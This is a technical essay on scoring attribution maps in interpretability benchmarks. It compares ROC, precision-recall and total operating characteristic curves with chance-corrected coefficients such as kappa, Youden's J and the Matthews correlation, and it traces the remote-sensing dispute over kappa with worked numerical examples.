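| CAM | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 47.0 |
| HaS | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 63.5 | 62.9 | 52.4 |
| NL-CCAM | 60.6 | 60.5 | 52.7 | 46.6 |

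Choosing the threshold outside the test set, using Selective Search boxes, moved TS-CAM from first to fourth and ACoL from fifth to first. With human boxes, the order stayed the same and no score changed by more than 0.6 points. Tuning a single threshold on thousands of test images therefore added little to the scores by itself. The order changed because the Selective Search boxes, which had an average IoU of only 0.45 with the human ones, gave poor thresholds. The trained models probably differed too, because three methods scored slightly higher with the validation threshold than with the one tuned on the test set, which is impossible for identical maps. The comparison is therefore not perfectly controlled.

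Some comparisons between methods do not depend on the threshold. *Region-CAM* (2025) found that its localisation scores varied with the threshold, but that its method beat three others at every threshold tried. ROC and precision-recall curves are designed to show such comparisons across all thresholds.

### The ROC curve

As the threshold falls, a map finds more of the target but also marks more of the background. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve traces this trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. The example map gives four points:

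| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing highlighted | 0 | 0 |
| Cut A | 10/70 = 0.14 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Cut B | 30/70 = 0.43 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| Everything highlighted | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines between the points enclose areas of 0.048, 0.238 and 0.571. They add up to an AUROC of 0.857.

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen target cell has a higher score than a randomly chosen background cell, with a tie counting as half. The example has 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The target cell has the higher score in 1,600 of them, the same score in 400 and the lower score in 100, so the area is (1,600 + 200)/2,100, which is 0.857 again.

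In a random map, either cell of a pair is equally likely to have the higher score, so the chance level is 0.5. The target's size does not affect this, because every pair has one cell from the target and one from the background. The area under the curve is also 0.5, because a random map that highlights a share q of the image highlights the same share of the target and of the background, so its points lie on the diagonal at every threshold.

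Because of the same property, AUROC can be high even when precision is low. In the earlier shrinking-target example, precision at Cut A fell from 0.67 to 0.20 while both rates stayed fixed, so AUROC would have stayed at 0.857. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, mark a point on a simulated ROC curve where precision is 0.87 with one positive for every 9 negatives, but 0.39 with one for every 99. The false positive rate is a share of the background, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms when the background is large. In an image of 10,000 cells with a 50-cell target, a map that finds the whole target with a false positive rate of 5% has about 500 false alarms, so only about one in eleven highlighted cells belongs to the target.

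### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve replaces the false positive rate with precision. On the example map, precision is 0.67 at a recall of 0.67 (Cut A) and 0.50 at a recall of 1 (Cut B). The usual way to compute the area, often called average precision, multiplies each precision by the recall gained since the previous threshold:

AUPRC = 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.61

Joining the two cuts with a straight line instead gives 0.64. The difference is small here but can grow when a map has few distinct values, so a paper needs to state which method it used. The straight line is also only approximate, because precision follows a curve between two thresholds.

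A random map has an expected precision of p at every threshold, so its expected precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at height p, and the area under it is p. The chance level of AUPRC is therefore 0.30 for the 30-cell target and 0.05 for a 5-cell one. *Best Practices for Applying and Interpreting the Total Operating Characteristic* (Honnef and Pontius, 2025) gives 0.5 as the expected area for random ranks under precision-recall curves too, but this is true only if the target fills half the image.

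Knowing the chance level is not enough to make areas from different targets comparable. The next table keeps the example's two rates at each cut and changes only the target's size in the 100-cell image.

| Target cells | AUROC | AUPRC | Chance AUPRC | AUPRC minus chance | AUPRC divided by chance | Share of possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
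| 60 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.12 |

The last column subtracts chance and divides by 1 − p, the largest possible gain over chance. None of the three corrected scores stays constant as p changes, and they don't all move in the same direction. Richardson and colleagues tested all three corrections in simulations and found the same result. The effect of p depends on the shape of each method's curve, so no single adjustment removes it for every method.

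Precision-recall areas are still useful for comparing methods on the same targets, provided the baseline is reported too. Choe and colleagues used this measure on the OpenImages photographs, where they had exact outlines. CAM averaged 60.5% and Integrated Gradients 57.5%. The central-blob baseline scored 46.7%, ahead of the 44.9% for SmoothGrad applied to guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method.

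### The dispute over small targets

Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare, as target cells are in an image with a small object. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that many false positives barely raise the false positive rate when negatives are plentiful. *VAE-Inf* makes the same argument for its fraud data.

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, tested AUROC on fraud, protein and ozone data in which positives made up 0.17% to 2.9% of cases. For each dataset, they compared 20 combinations of a classifier and a way of rebalancing the training data. AUROC was often close to its maximum, even for weak models, which made the models hard to tell apart. They recommend other scores as primary measures, with AUPRC as a supplement for ranking. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues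 (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also conclude from clinical data that AUROC is insufficient when classes are imbalanced, and ask for separate results for each class.

Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC, arguing that it is useful because it ignores how rare the positives are. They simulated a weak, a middling and a strong classifier on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same, as did the classifiers' ranking, while AUPRC changed drastically. A high AUROC on rare positives therefore correctly describes how well the scores separate positives from negatives, and is not inflated. It does not show how many false alarms that separation will produce on a particular dataset.

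McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that, apart from a fixed dependence on p, both areas average the false positive rate at the scores of the positive cases, but AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases above that score. For an attribution map, this share is q, so AUPRC divides by 0.3 at Cut A and by 0.6 at Cut B. The same false positive rate therefore lowers AUPRC twice as much at Cut A, the stricter cut.

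AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, whether positives are rare or common. Suppose we swap a background cell with the target cell ranked just below it, in a map of the 100-cell image with no ties. The swap corrects one of the 2,100 pairs, so AUROC rises by about 0.0005 wherever it happens. AUPRC rises by 0.017 if the two cells are ranked first and second, but by only 0.0003 if they are ranked 50th and 51st and 24 target cells rank above them.

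McDermott and colleagues also searched for the origin of the advice and found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. Imani and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich with proving that AUPRC is more informative for rare positives. Richardson and colleagues trace the preference to an aside in the same paper, which was based on intuition, without numerical evidence. According to *Resolving power* (2023), Davis and Goadrich showed that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve on a given dataset, and that both areas rank two methods the same way when one method's curve is never below the other's.

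The two areas can rank a pair of maps differently only when the maps' curves cross. Suppose a second, sharper map of the example image ranks 18 target cells above all others. The other 12 target cells are tied with 50 background cells, and the remaining 20 background cells come last. This map's AUROC equals the example map's, at 0.857, but its AUPRC is 0.75 instead of 0.61. The sharper map is better for someone who looks only at the brightest cells, but finding the whole target requires highlighting 80 cells on it, compared with 60 on the example map.

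Neither side's main evidence refutes the other's. Imani and colleagues are right that differences are hard to see when a score is near its ceiling, but their explanation for the ceiling is weaker. They attribute it to comparisons between pairs of negatives, although AUROC, by their own definition, compares only positives with negatives. McDermott and colleagues reply to complaints about high values that a score for comparing models needs to reward the right improvements, however high its values are. That is a good answer for someone choosing between methods, but not for a reader who takes a score of 0.95 to mean that most highlighted cells are correct.

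In interpretability, AUROC suits comparisons across targets of different sizes, at least as far as chance is concerned, though it can fail badly in tests of neuron labels. AUPRC suits comparisons on the same targets when people will look mainly at the strongest highlights. McDermott and colleagues similarly favour AUPRC for search tasks in which false positives matter a lot. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both areas, because a model with a high AUROC can still have low precision among its top predictions.

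Benchmarks that pool the cells of many images need more care with AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly chose changes that raised either the overall AUPRC or the overall AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in one version made results for the other group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both. Images with large and small targets resemble these groups, so a pooled AUPRC may favour progress on large targets. The paper's theorem about this bias assumes that scores are accurate probabilities for the group with fewer positives. Attribution values are not, so the theorem does not establish the bias for attribution benchmarks, and it remains a risk to test for.

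A compromise is to measure only the part of the ROC curve with few false positives. Richardson and colleagues used false positive rates up to 0.1 and applied a standard rescaling that keeps chance at 0.5. The example map scores about 0.60 on this partial area, far below its 0.857 on the full area. The limit needs to suit the target, because with 5 target cells and 95 background cells, a rate of 0.1 still allows 9 or 10 false positives, about twice the number of target cells.

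### The total operating characteristic

Neither curve shows how large the target is or how many cells a map highlights. *The total operating characteristic to measure diagnostic ability* (Pontius and Si, 2014) proposed a curve that shows both, for research on land change. The total operating characteristic (TOC) plots hits against hits plus false alarms, so the horizontal axis is the number of highlighted cells, from 0 to the whole image, and the vertical axis runs from 0 to the size of the target.

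All possible points lie inside a parallelogram. For the example, its corners are at (0, 0), (30, 30), (100, 30) and (70, 0), with the number of highlighted cells first:

```
hits
 30 |                +--------------B-------------------+
 25 |             /         *                   .    /
 20 |           /    A                 .           /
 15 |        /   *             .                /
 10 |      /  *        .                      /
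  5 |   / *   .                            /
  0 | +----------------------------------+
      0         20        40        60        80        100
                      highlighted cells

  A, B = the two cuts    * = rest of the curve    . = random map
```

The left edge shows a perfect start, where every highlighted cell is a hit. The right edge shows the worst case, where the map highlights all the background before it reaches those hits. The dotted line shows the random map, which gains 30 hits over 100 cells. From B, the curve follows the top edge to the right-hand corner because no target cells are left to find.

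Each point's position gives all four counts. Cut A is at a height of 20, so it has 20 hits, and the top edge is 10 higher, so it has 10 misses. At that height, the left edge is at 20 highlighted cells and the right edge is at 90. Cut A is at 30, which is 10 from the left edge and 60 from the right, so it has 10 false alarms and 60 correct rejections.

The area under the curve and inside the parallelogram is 1,800 out of a possible 2,100. These are the same numbers as in the count of pairs, so the TOC has the same area as the ROC curve, 0.857. Unlike the ROC curve, the TOC also shows the target's size. For a target of 90 cells, the parallelogram is only 10 cells wide, so the curves for a perfect map and a random one are almost the same.

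Honnef and Pontius applied the TOC to the spread of cropland in western Bahia, Brazil. Of 74.6 million pixels without crops in 2010, 7.75 million had crops by 2020. Ranking pixels by their distance to large patches of existing crops gave an area under the curve of 0.84. At the threshold where the number of highlighted pixels was closest to the number that gained crops, the ranking had 3.1 million hits, 4.6 million false alarms and 4.6 million misses. Precision was therefore about 0.40 and IoU 0.25. Highlighting the correct number of pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.05, so the ranking did well above chance, but much less well than a reader might expect from an area of 0.84.

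Their recommendations also apply to attribution maps. A paper that reports the area under the curve should also show the curve, mark the thresholds on it, and highlight the one at which the marked part of the map is the same size as the target. In the diagram, that threshold is Cut A, directly below the upper left corner.

### What an area leaves out

The area under a curve combines every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Two thirds of the example map's AUROC comes from thresholds that highlight more than 60 of the 100 cells. People looking at an attribution map usually see a much smaller region stand out, and a researcher using the map to choose which cells to remove from an image has to choose how many.

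The example map and the sharper map have the same AUROC, but which one is better depends on that choice. The table gives each map's expected hits when ties are broken at random.

| Highlighted cells | Example map | Sharper map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| 60 | 30.0 | 26.1 | 18.0 |

AUPRC ranks the sharper map higher, which is right at 18 cells but wrong at 60. *The Total Operating Characteristic from Stratified Random Sampling* (Liu and Pontius, 2021) makes this kind of comparison for three satellite indices used to map floods. It finds that a vegetation index detects water better than an index designed for water at the threshold where the mapped amount of water matches the actual amount. If a benchmark's designers know how much of each map users will see, they can score the maps at that share and use the chance level for the same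 share.

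## Does kappa correct for chance, and why did remote sensing turn against it?

A chance level shows where a score starts, but not how far a method has moved from there towards a perfect result. Statisticians usually measure this by dividing the margin over chance by the largest margin possible:

corrected score = (observed − expected)/(maximum − expected)

The observed score is what the map scored, the expected score is the chance level, and the maximum is the best score any map could get. A perfect map has a corrected score of 1, a map at chance has 0, and a map below chance has a negative score. In the video benchmark of Trędowicz and colleagues, Layer-CAM scored 66% and a random map scored 44%. Layer-CAM's corrected score is therefore (66 − 44)/(100 − 44), or 0.39, which is about two fifths of the way from random to perfect pointing.

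Kappa is the best-known score of this form. Remote sensing researchers adopted it in the early 1980s to check maps made from satellite images, and some have been trying to get rid of it since the 1990s.

### Kappa on the two cuts

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for comparing two people who sort the same cases into categories. In a localisation benchmark, the attribution map and the annotation replace the two people. They agree on every hit and every correct rejection, so the observed score is accuracy, the share of cells that are either hits or correct rejections.

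A random map highlights a share q of the cells, whether or not they belong to the target. On average, it agrees with the annotation on a share pq of the image by highlighting target cells, and on a share (1 − p)(1 − q) by leaving background cells alone. The maximum accuracy is 1, so:

expected accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy)/(1 − expected accuracy)

For the example image, where the target fills 30 of the 100 cells:

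| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted share (q) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 | 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.22/0.42 = 0.524 | 0.24/0.54 = 0.444 |

The cuts tied on IoU and Dice, but Cut A has the higher kappa.

Correcting Dice for chance gives exactly the same numbers as correcting accuracy, even though accuracy includes correct rejections and Dice does not. Both cuts have a Dice score of 0.667, with chance levels of 0.30 for Cut A and 0.40 for Cut B. The corrected scores are 0.367/0.70 = 0.524 and 0.267/0.60 = 0.444. They match the corrected accuracies because both corrections simplify to 2(h − pq)/(p + q − 2pq), where h is the share of all cells that are hits. A benchmark that corrects Dice in this way is therefore reporting kappa, even if it calls the score something else. Corrected IoU is a different score, at 0.39 for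 Cut A and 0.33 for Cut B.

### Two coefficients that reverse the order

Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For Cut A it is 0.667 − 0.143 = 0.524, and for Cut B it is 1 − 0.429 = 0.571. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends J for checking language models that grade other models' answers, notes that J is the vertical distance between a point on the ROC plot and the diagonal where random maps lie.

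The Matthews correlation treats the map and the annotation as two lists of zeros and ones, with one entry per cell, and computes the ordinary correlation between them:

Matthews correlation = (H × R − F × M)/√((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

It is 1,100/2,100 = 0.524 for Cut A and 1,200/2,245 = 0.535 for Cut B. Kappa therefore ranks Cut A first, while J and the Matthews correlation rank Cut B first.

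All three coefficients start from the same quantity, the number of hits beyond what a random map would get. A random map that highlights 30 cells averages 9 hits, so Cut A's 20 hits are a surplus of 11. A random map that highlights 60 cells averages 18, so Cut B's 30 hits are a surplus of 12. The coefficients differ only in what they divide this surplus by:

| Coefficient | Divisor | Cut A | Cut B |
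|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | N × ((p + q)/2 − pq) | 11/21 = 0.524 | 12/27 = 0.444 |
| Youden's J | N × p(1 − p) | 11/21 = 0.524 | 12/21 = 0.571 |
| Matthews correlation | N × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)) | 11/21 = 0.524 | 12/22.4 = 0.535 |

When a map highlights as many cells as the target contains, the three divisors are equal, so Cut A has the same score in every row.

The reversal happens because the two coefficients define chance differently. J is the general correction applied to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of the target that the map highlights and the share of the background that it leaves unhighlighted. A random map scores 0.5 on this average however much it highlights. Going from Cut A to Cut B adds 10 target cells, a third of the target, and 20 background cells, only two sevenths of the background. Balanced accuracy therefore rises while its chance level stays at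 0.5.

Kappa uses plain accuracy, which counts every cell equally, so moving from Cut A to Cut B gains 10 correct cells and loses 20. Its chance level also changes with the highlighted share, falling from 0.58 to 0.46. Cut B exceeds chance by slightly more than Cut A does, 0.24 against 0.22, but the distance from chance to perfect accuracy grows from 0.42 to 0.54.

No map that highlights 60 cells could have covered more of that distance. The target has only 30 cells, so at least 30 of the 60 must be false alarms, which limits kappa to 0.444. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes this ceiling, which drops as the predicted amount moves away from the true amount. In *Quantification Error Versus Location Error in Comparison of Categorical Maps*, Pontius (2000) proposed kappa for location, a version that uses the ceiling as the maximum in its formula. Cut A still scores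 0.524 on this version, but Cut B scores a perfect 1.

Cut B's lower kappa is fair if the method itself selected the 60 cells, because highlighting an area twice the size of the target is then the method's error. If a researcher chose the threshold, the lower kappa reflects that choice rather than a fault in the method.

Kappa also treats misses and false alarms the same. Suppose a map highlights 30 cells, all of them inside a target of 60. It has 30 misses and no false alarms, the reverse of Cut B, yet it has the same kappa, 0.444. This symmetry makes sense when comparing two people of equal standing. J is 0.50 for the new map and 0.571 for Cut B, because it measures misses as a share of the target and false alarms as a share of the background.

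Such disagreements are unusual. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) computed these coefficients for 9,261 hypothetical combinations of prevalence and the two error rates, and found rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between the coefficients. But the combinations range from perfect classifiers to ones that are almost always wrong, and any sensible score would separate those. The methods in a benchmark are usually much closer in performance.

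### Kappa on a smaller target

For the shrinking targets of the earlier table, with Cut A's two rates held fixed, the three coefficients are:

| Target cells | Accuracy | Expected accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

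Kappa falls from 0.52 to 0.25 when the target shrinks from 30 cells to 5, and it falls about as far when the target grows to fill most of the image. J stays the same because it depends only on the two rates. Accuracy rises as the target shrinks because this map labels a larger share of background cells correctly than target cells.

Only about 3 of the 17 highlighted cells belong to the 5-cell target, so a user looking at the map would see mostly false alarms. The low kappa correctly reflects this, while J does not. But a reader who compares a kappa of 0.52 on one benchmark with 0.25 on another can't tell whether the methods differ or only the targets.

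Which of the two cuts has the higher kappa depends on target size. With both cuts' rates held fixed, Cut B scores 0.62 and Cut A 0.49 on a 60-cell target, but on the 5-cell target Cut B scores 0.12 and Cut A 0.25. The order also reverses under the Matthews correlation, with Cut A ahead by 0.30 to 0.25 on the 5-cell target. Only J ranks the cuts in the same order at every target size.

### How kappa entered remote sensing

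Software turns a satellite image into a land cover map by assigning each pixel to a class such as forest, farmland or water. To check the map, researchers compare a sample of pixels with what is on the ground and count the matches in a table called an error matrix or confusion matrix. Before the 1980s, they usually summarized the results as the percentage of pixels classified correctly.

That percentage can mislead badly when one class is rare. If 2% of a region has changed, a map that shows no change is 98% correct. Similarly, an attribution map that highlights nothing is 95% accurate when the target is 5 cells in 100. The accuracy expected by chance is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Kappa handled this problem well, which explains much of its appeal.

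Kappa entered remote sensing as a measure of agreement between people. Congalton and Mead (1983), in *A Quantitative Method to Test for Consistency and Correctness in Photointerpretation*, used a computer program named KAPPA to compare people who interpret aerial photographs. Later that year, Congalton, Oderwald and Mead (1983), in *Assessing Landsat Classification Accuracy Using Discrete Multivariate Analysis Statistical Techniques*, applied the approach to maps from the Landsat satellites. Chrisman, in *Beyond Accuracy Assessment*, complained that percentage correct had "shaky statistical foundations" and recommended kappa as easier to compare between studies. *Statistical evaluation of accuracy for digital cartographic data bases* had a more practical motive. People who received a digital map tended to lay it over a printed one and check it by eye, and cartographers wanted a statistic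 that served the same purpose.

Jiang and Liu (2011), in *On Chance-Adjusted Measures for Accuracy Assessment in Remote Sensing Image Classification*, trace the main arguments that kappa's supporters later made. They said that kappa used every cell of the error matrix, and that it allowed comparisons between matrices because it removed chance agreement. Researchers could also test whether two kappas differed significantly. By 2011, according to Jiang and Liu, many researchers felt obliged to report kappa.

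### Fixed chance levels

In an early objection, *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (1992) accepted the idea of correcting for chance but argued that kappa corrects too much. Kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from the totals of each class on the map and on the ground. In his view, these totals already partly reflect the classifier's skill. A good classifier assigns about the right number of pixels to forest because it recognises forest, and kappa counts part of the resulting agreement as chance.

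His alternative, taken from the psychologists Brennan and Prediger, fixes the chance level at one divided by the number of classes. He tried it on an error matrix from the 1983 Landsat paper, with 659 sampled cases, four classes and an accuracy of 0.766. Kappa's chance level was 0.409, which gave a kappa of 0.605. With a fixed chance level of 0.25, the score rose to 0.688.

Pontius made a similar proposal in 2000, using a model that predicted where new housing would appear in the Ipswich watershed in Massachusetts between 1985 and 1991. The model classified 91% of cells correctly but had a kappa of only 0.12. With chance agreement fixed at one half, the model scored 0.82. Pontius thought the low kappa misleading, because it gave the model no credit for predicting that only a small part of the watershed would change.

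His own figures suggest that kappa was closer to the truth. Housing spread over 2% of the watershed, but the model predicted that it would spread over 8%. A map showing no new housing would have been 98% correct, and with a fixed chance level it would have scored 0.96, well above the model's score.

This problem makes the fixed-chance correction unusable for attribution maps. With only two categories, the chance level is fixed at 0.5. On a 5-cell target, a random map that highlights 5 cells has an expected accuracy of 0.905 and a corrected score of 0.81. Cut A's rates give an accuracy of 0.85 and a corrected score of 0.70 on the same target, both lower than the random map's. A map that highlights nothing has a corrected score of 0.90, higher than either.

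The disagreement is about whether getting the amount of each category right deserves credit. *Interrater Agreement Measures* (Field and Hsu, 2003) describes the fixed-chance coefficient as a deliberate way to reward raters who agree about how common each category is. That reward can be reasonable for doctors who know how rare a disease is, or for a model that has to predict how much land will change. An attribution map usually doesn't predict an amount, because the researcher picks the threshold that determines how much is highlighted.

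Gwet's AC1, another popular replacement, has the same weakness. It averages the two shares, p and q, to get s, and uses 2s(1 − s) as the chance level. That level approaches zero when one category is rare, which is when random agreement is highest. The random map with 5 highlighted cells would get an AC1 of about 0.90. Vach and Gerke (2023) compare the basic properties of the two coefficients in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*.

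### The case against kappa

In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) examined five versions of the coefficient, some of which Pontius had derived himself, and called them "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the uses they had seen in remote sensing. Their main objection was that kappa compares a real map with a baseline of maps in which the amount of each class, its placement, or both are random. They recommended replacing all five versions with two simpler measures, quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement. They also criticised researchers for computing kappa directly from a sample of pixels without first estimating the matrix for the whole map. That step is unnecessary when a benchmark scores every cell of an image.

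Foody (2020), in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, examined seven arguments for kappa and rejected them all. He considered some irrelevant because they apply equally to simpler scores. Researchers can also compute percentage correct for each class, estimate its uncertainty and test whether it differs between two maps. He considered others false, including the claim that kappa uses the whole error matrix. Kappa uses only the diagonal and the row and column totals, so with three or more classes, different arrangements of errors can give the same kappa. With two categories, as in a localisation benchmark, the diagonal and totals determine the whole matrix, so no information is lost. Three of his objections are more fundamental.

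Foody argues that chance is irrelevant to accuracy because a pixel's label is either right or wrong, and map users need to know how many are wrong, whatever the reason. A label that is correct by chance is as useful to someone planning a road through a wetland as any other correct label. He repeats an earlier critic's description of lucky agreement as a "windfall gain" that nobody needs to remove.

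He also argues that kappa models chance badly. Its formula assumes two independent raters, but the ground data are supposed to be the truth. Nor does any real landscape look like a random scatter of classes. Jiang and Liu report a related objection, that the calculation is circular. The expected agreement is the agreement we would get if the software assigned labels at random in certain proportions, but those proportions come from a classification that was not random.

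His remaining objection is that kappa depends on prevalence, the share of cases that belong to the class, which is p in a localisation benchmark. Researchers had turned to kappa partly to escape this problem with percentage correct. Foody demonstrates how large the effect is with matrices of 1,000 cases:

| Matrix | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
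| Highest kappa at 95% accuracy | 475 | 50 | 0 | 475 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Lowest kappa at 95% accuracy | 0 | 25 | 25 | 950 | 0.950 | −0.026 |
| Accurate for both classes | 40 | 47 | 2 | 911 | 0.951 | 0.592 |

An accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with any kappa from −0.026 to 0.900. That range covers every grade, from "poor" to "almost perfect", on the scale most often used to interpret kappa, which the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. The map in the last row correctly labels at least 95% of the cases in each class, but its agreement is only "moderate" on that scale. (The counts in that row actually give 0.597, a difference too small to affect the argument.) The same map would count as "good" on a rival scale.

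In another set of matrices, Foody fixes accuracy at 90% within each class and changes only the prevalence. Kappa is 0.80 when the class makes up half the cases, 0.59 at 10%, 0.43 at 5% and 0.14 at 1%, while J is 0.80 in all four.

These examples show that kappa and accuracy can disagree, but not that accuracy is the better measure. The map with a negative kappa missed all 25 cases it was meant to find, and Foody concedes that kappa is useful for exposing this. In the accurate map, 47 of the 87 cases labelled as the rare class are false alarms, so its precision is 0.46 and its IoU 0.45. Foody judges accuracy by the share of each true class that the map labels correctly, which leaves out how often the map's labels are right. For a user who plans to visit every flagged site, a kappa of about 0.6 describes this map better than an accuracy of 95%.

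Jiang and Liu add that kappa is redundant, citing reviews of published maps in which it correlated strongly with accuracy. But on small targets the two can move in opposite directions. In the shrinking-target table, accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while kappa drops by half.

### Kappa's survival and its defenders

The campaign against kappa had mixed results. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, checked 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*. Only half had followed its advice to stop using kappa, and a quarter had both stopped and adopted its proposed replacement. *ConvVitMamba* (2026), which classifies land from images with many colour bands, still lists kappa as one of three standard scores. It also describes a kappa of 0 as complete disagreement, although 0 means agreement at the chance level. This supports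 Foody's complaint that people misread the coefficient.

Some recent work defends chance correction. *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) accepts that kappa depends on the balance between classes, but considers this inevitable and correct when the aim is to classify both classes well. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) prefers kappa's divisor to that of the Matthews correlation because it is easy to interpret as the distance from chance to a perfect classifier. The Matthews divisor depends more on how often the classifier predicts each class, which favours classifiers with lopsided predictions.

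Dismissing a low kappa can be a mistake. For a wheat map, *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026) reports a precision of 0.863, an F1 (Dice) of 0.779 and an accuracy of 0.676, but a kappa of only 0.188. The paper denies that the low kappa indicates weak performance and attributes much of it to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one class dominates. But it acknowledges that the map also makes real errors on land without wheat.

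The reported scores imply that wheat made up about 81% of the reference cases and that the map labelled about 66% of cases as wheat. Labelling the same proportion at random would give a precision of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.73, so the map is only about 0.05 above chance on each. J, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is also low, at about 0.24. The apparent paradox arises mostly because large targets inflate precision and F1.

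Researchers who compare human annotators still disagree about which chance level to use. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that expected agreement is derived from an assumption about how people would label things without any shared understanding, and is never observed. Different assumptions suit different questions, so they advise researchers to choose an assumption before seeing the results, and to publish the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

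*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) gives an example in which the assumption determines whether agreement appears to rise or fall. Four AI systems looked for debt terms in companies' annual filings, and the study compared their answers under two rules about which documents count. Switching rules raised kappa for all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, and lowered AC1 for all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. A change in raw agreement would have moved both coefficients in the same direction. They diverged entirely because of their chance terms, which moved by about 0.03 in opposite directions as the prevalence got closer to one half.

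### Which objections apply to attribution maps

Foody's claim that chance is irrelevant depends on distinguishing the accuracy of a map from the skill of the classifier that made it, and he accepts that assessing skill needs a different kind of analysis. A land cover map is a finished product, and its users benefit from every correct label. In an interpretability benchmark, the annotation already shows where the dog is, so nobody needs the attribution map to find it. The score is useful only as evidence of how the method will perform on images without an annotation. A method that hits large targets by luck will miss small ones, so the score has to exclude lucky hits. Foody's objection therefore mostly does not apply to these benchmarks, although raw precision is still the right number for someone who wants to know how much of a highlighted region lies on the heart or the dog.

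Replacing kappa with J doesn't answer the objection that random placement is the wrong comparison. All three coefficients are zero when the number of hits is pqN, the average for a map that favours no part of the image. In the video benchmark's pointing game, Integrated Gradients has a corrected score of 0.46 against random pointing, but 0 against a fixed map of the centre. The best method drops from 0.82 to 0.67, and Layer-CAM falls below zero.

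Attribution benchmarks avoid two parts of this objection. The circularity disappears when the researcher fixes the highlighted share in advance, for example at the top 25% of cells, because the share then doesn't depend on what the method found. Clumping also matters less for kappa than for IoU. For a fixed p and q, kappa rises linearly with the number of hits, so its average is still zero for random patches of adjoining cells, as long as every cell is equally likely to be highlighted. But kappa varies much more across random patches than across random sets of scattered cells, so a single high kappa is weaker evidence when the highlighted cells are clumped.

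The dependence on prevalence remains too, and it may be more of a problem here than in remote sensing, because target sizes vary from image to image within a single benchmark. If two methods have the same true and false positive rates, the one tested on very small or very large targets will have a lower kappa. J is the obvious alternative, but it stays constant only if the rates do, and they can change with the framing of the picture. Adding 900 unhighlighted cells of empty background to the example image, which left IoU and Dice unchanged, has this effect:

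| | Kappa, 100 cells | Kappa, 1,000 cells | J, 100 cells | J, 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Cut B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Both coefficients go up, although the cuts highlight the same cells as before. Cut B's J is now almost perfect even though half of what it highlights is background. Leaving 900 more cells unmarked is a success if they contained things the method might have wrongly highlighted, but not if they are blank sky. The formulas don't take into account what the cells contain, so a benchmark with wide empty margins will produce high values of J.

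Relevance rank accuracy highlights as many cells as the target contains. Kappa, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation then all equal (precision − p)/(1 − p), where p is the target's share of the cells, so there is no need to choose between them. In the satellite benchmark of Klotz and colleagues, the best rank accuracy was the same on BigEarthNet and DeepGlobe, but correcting it with the random maps' measured scores in place of p gives about 0.10 on BigEarthNet and 0.17 on DeepGlobe.

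## What do quantity and allocation disagreement show?

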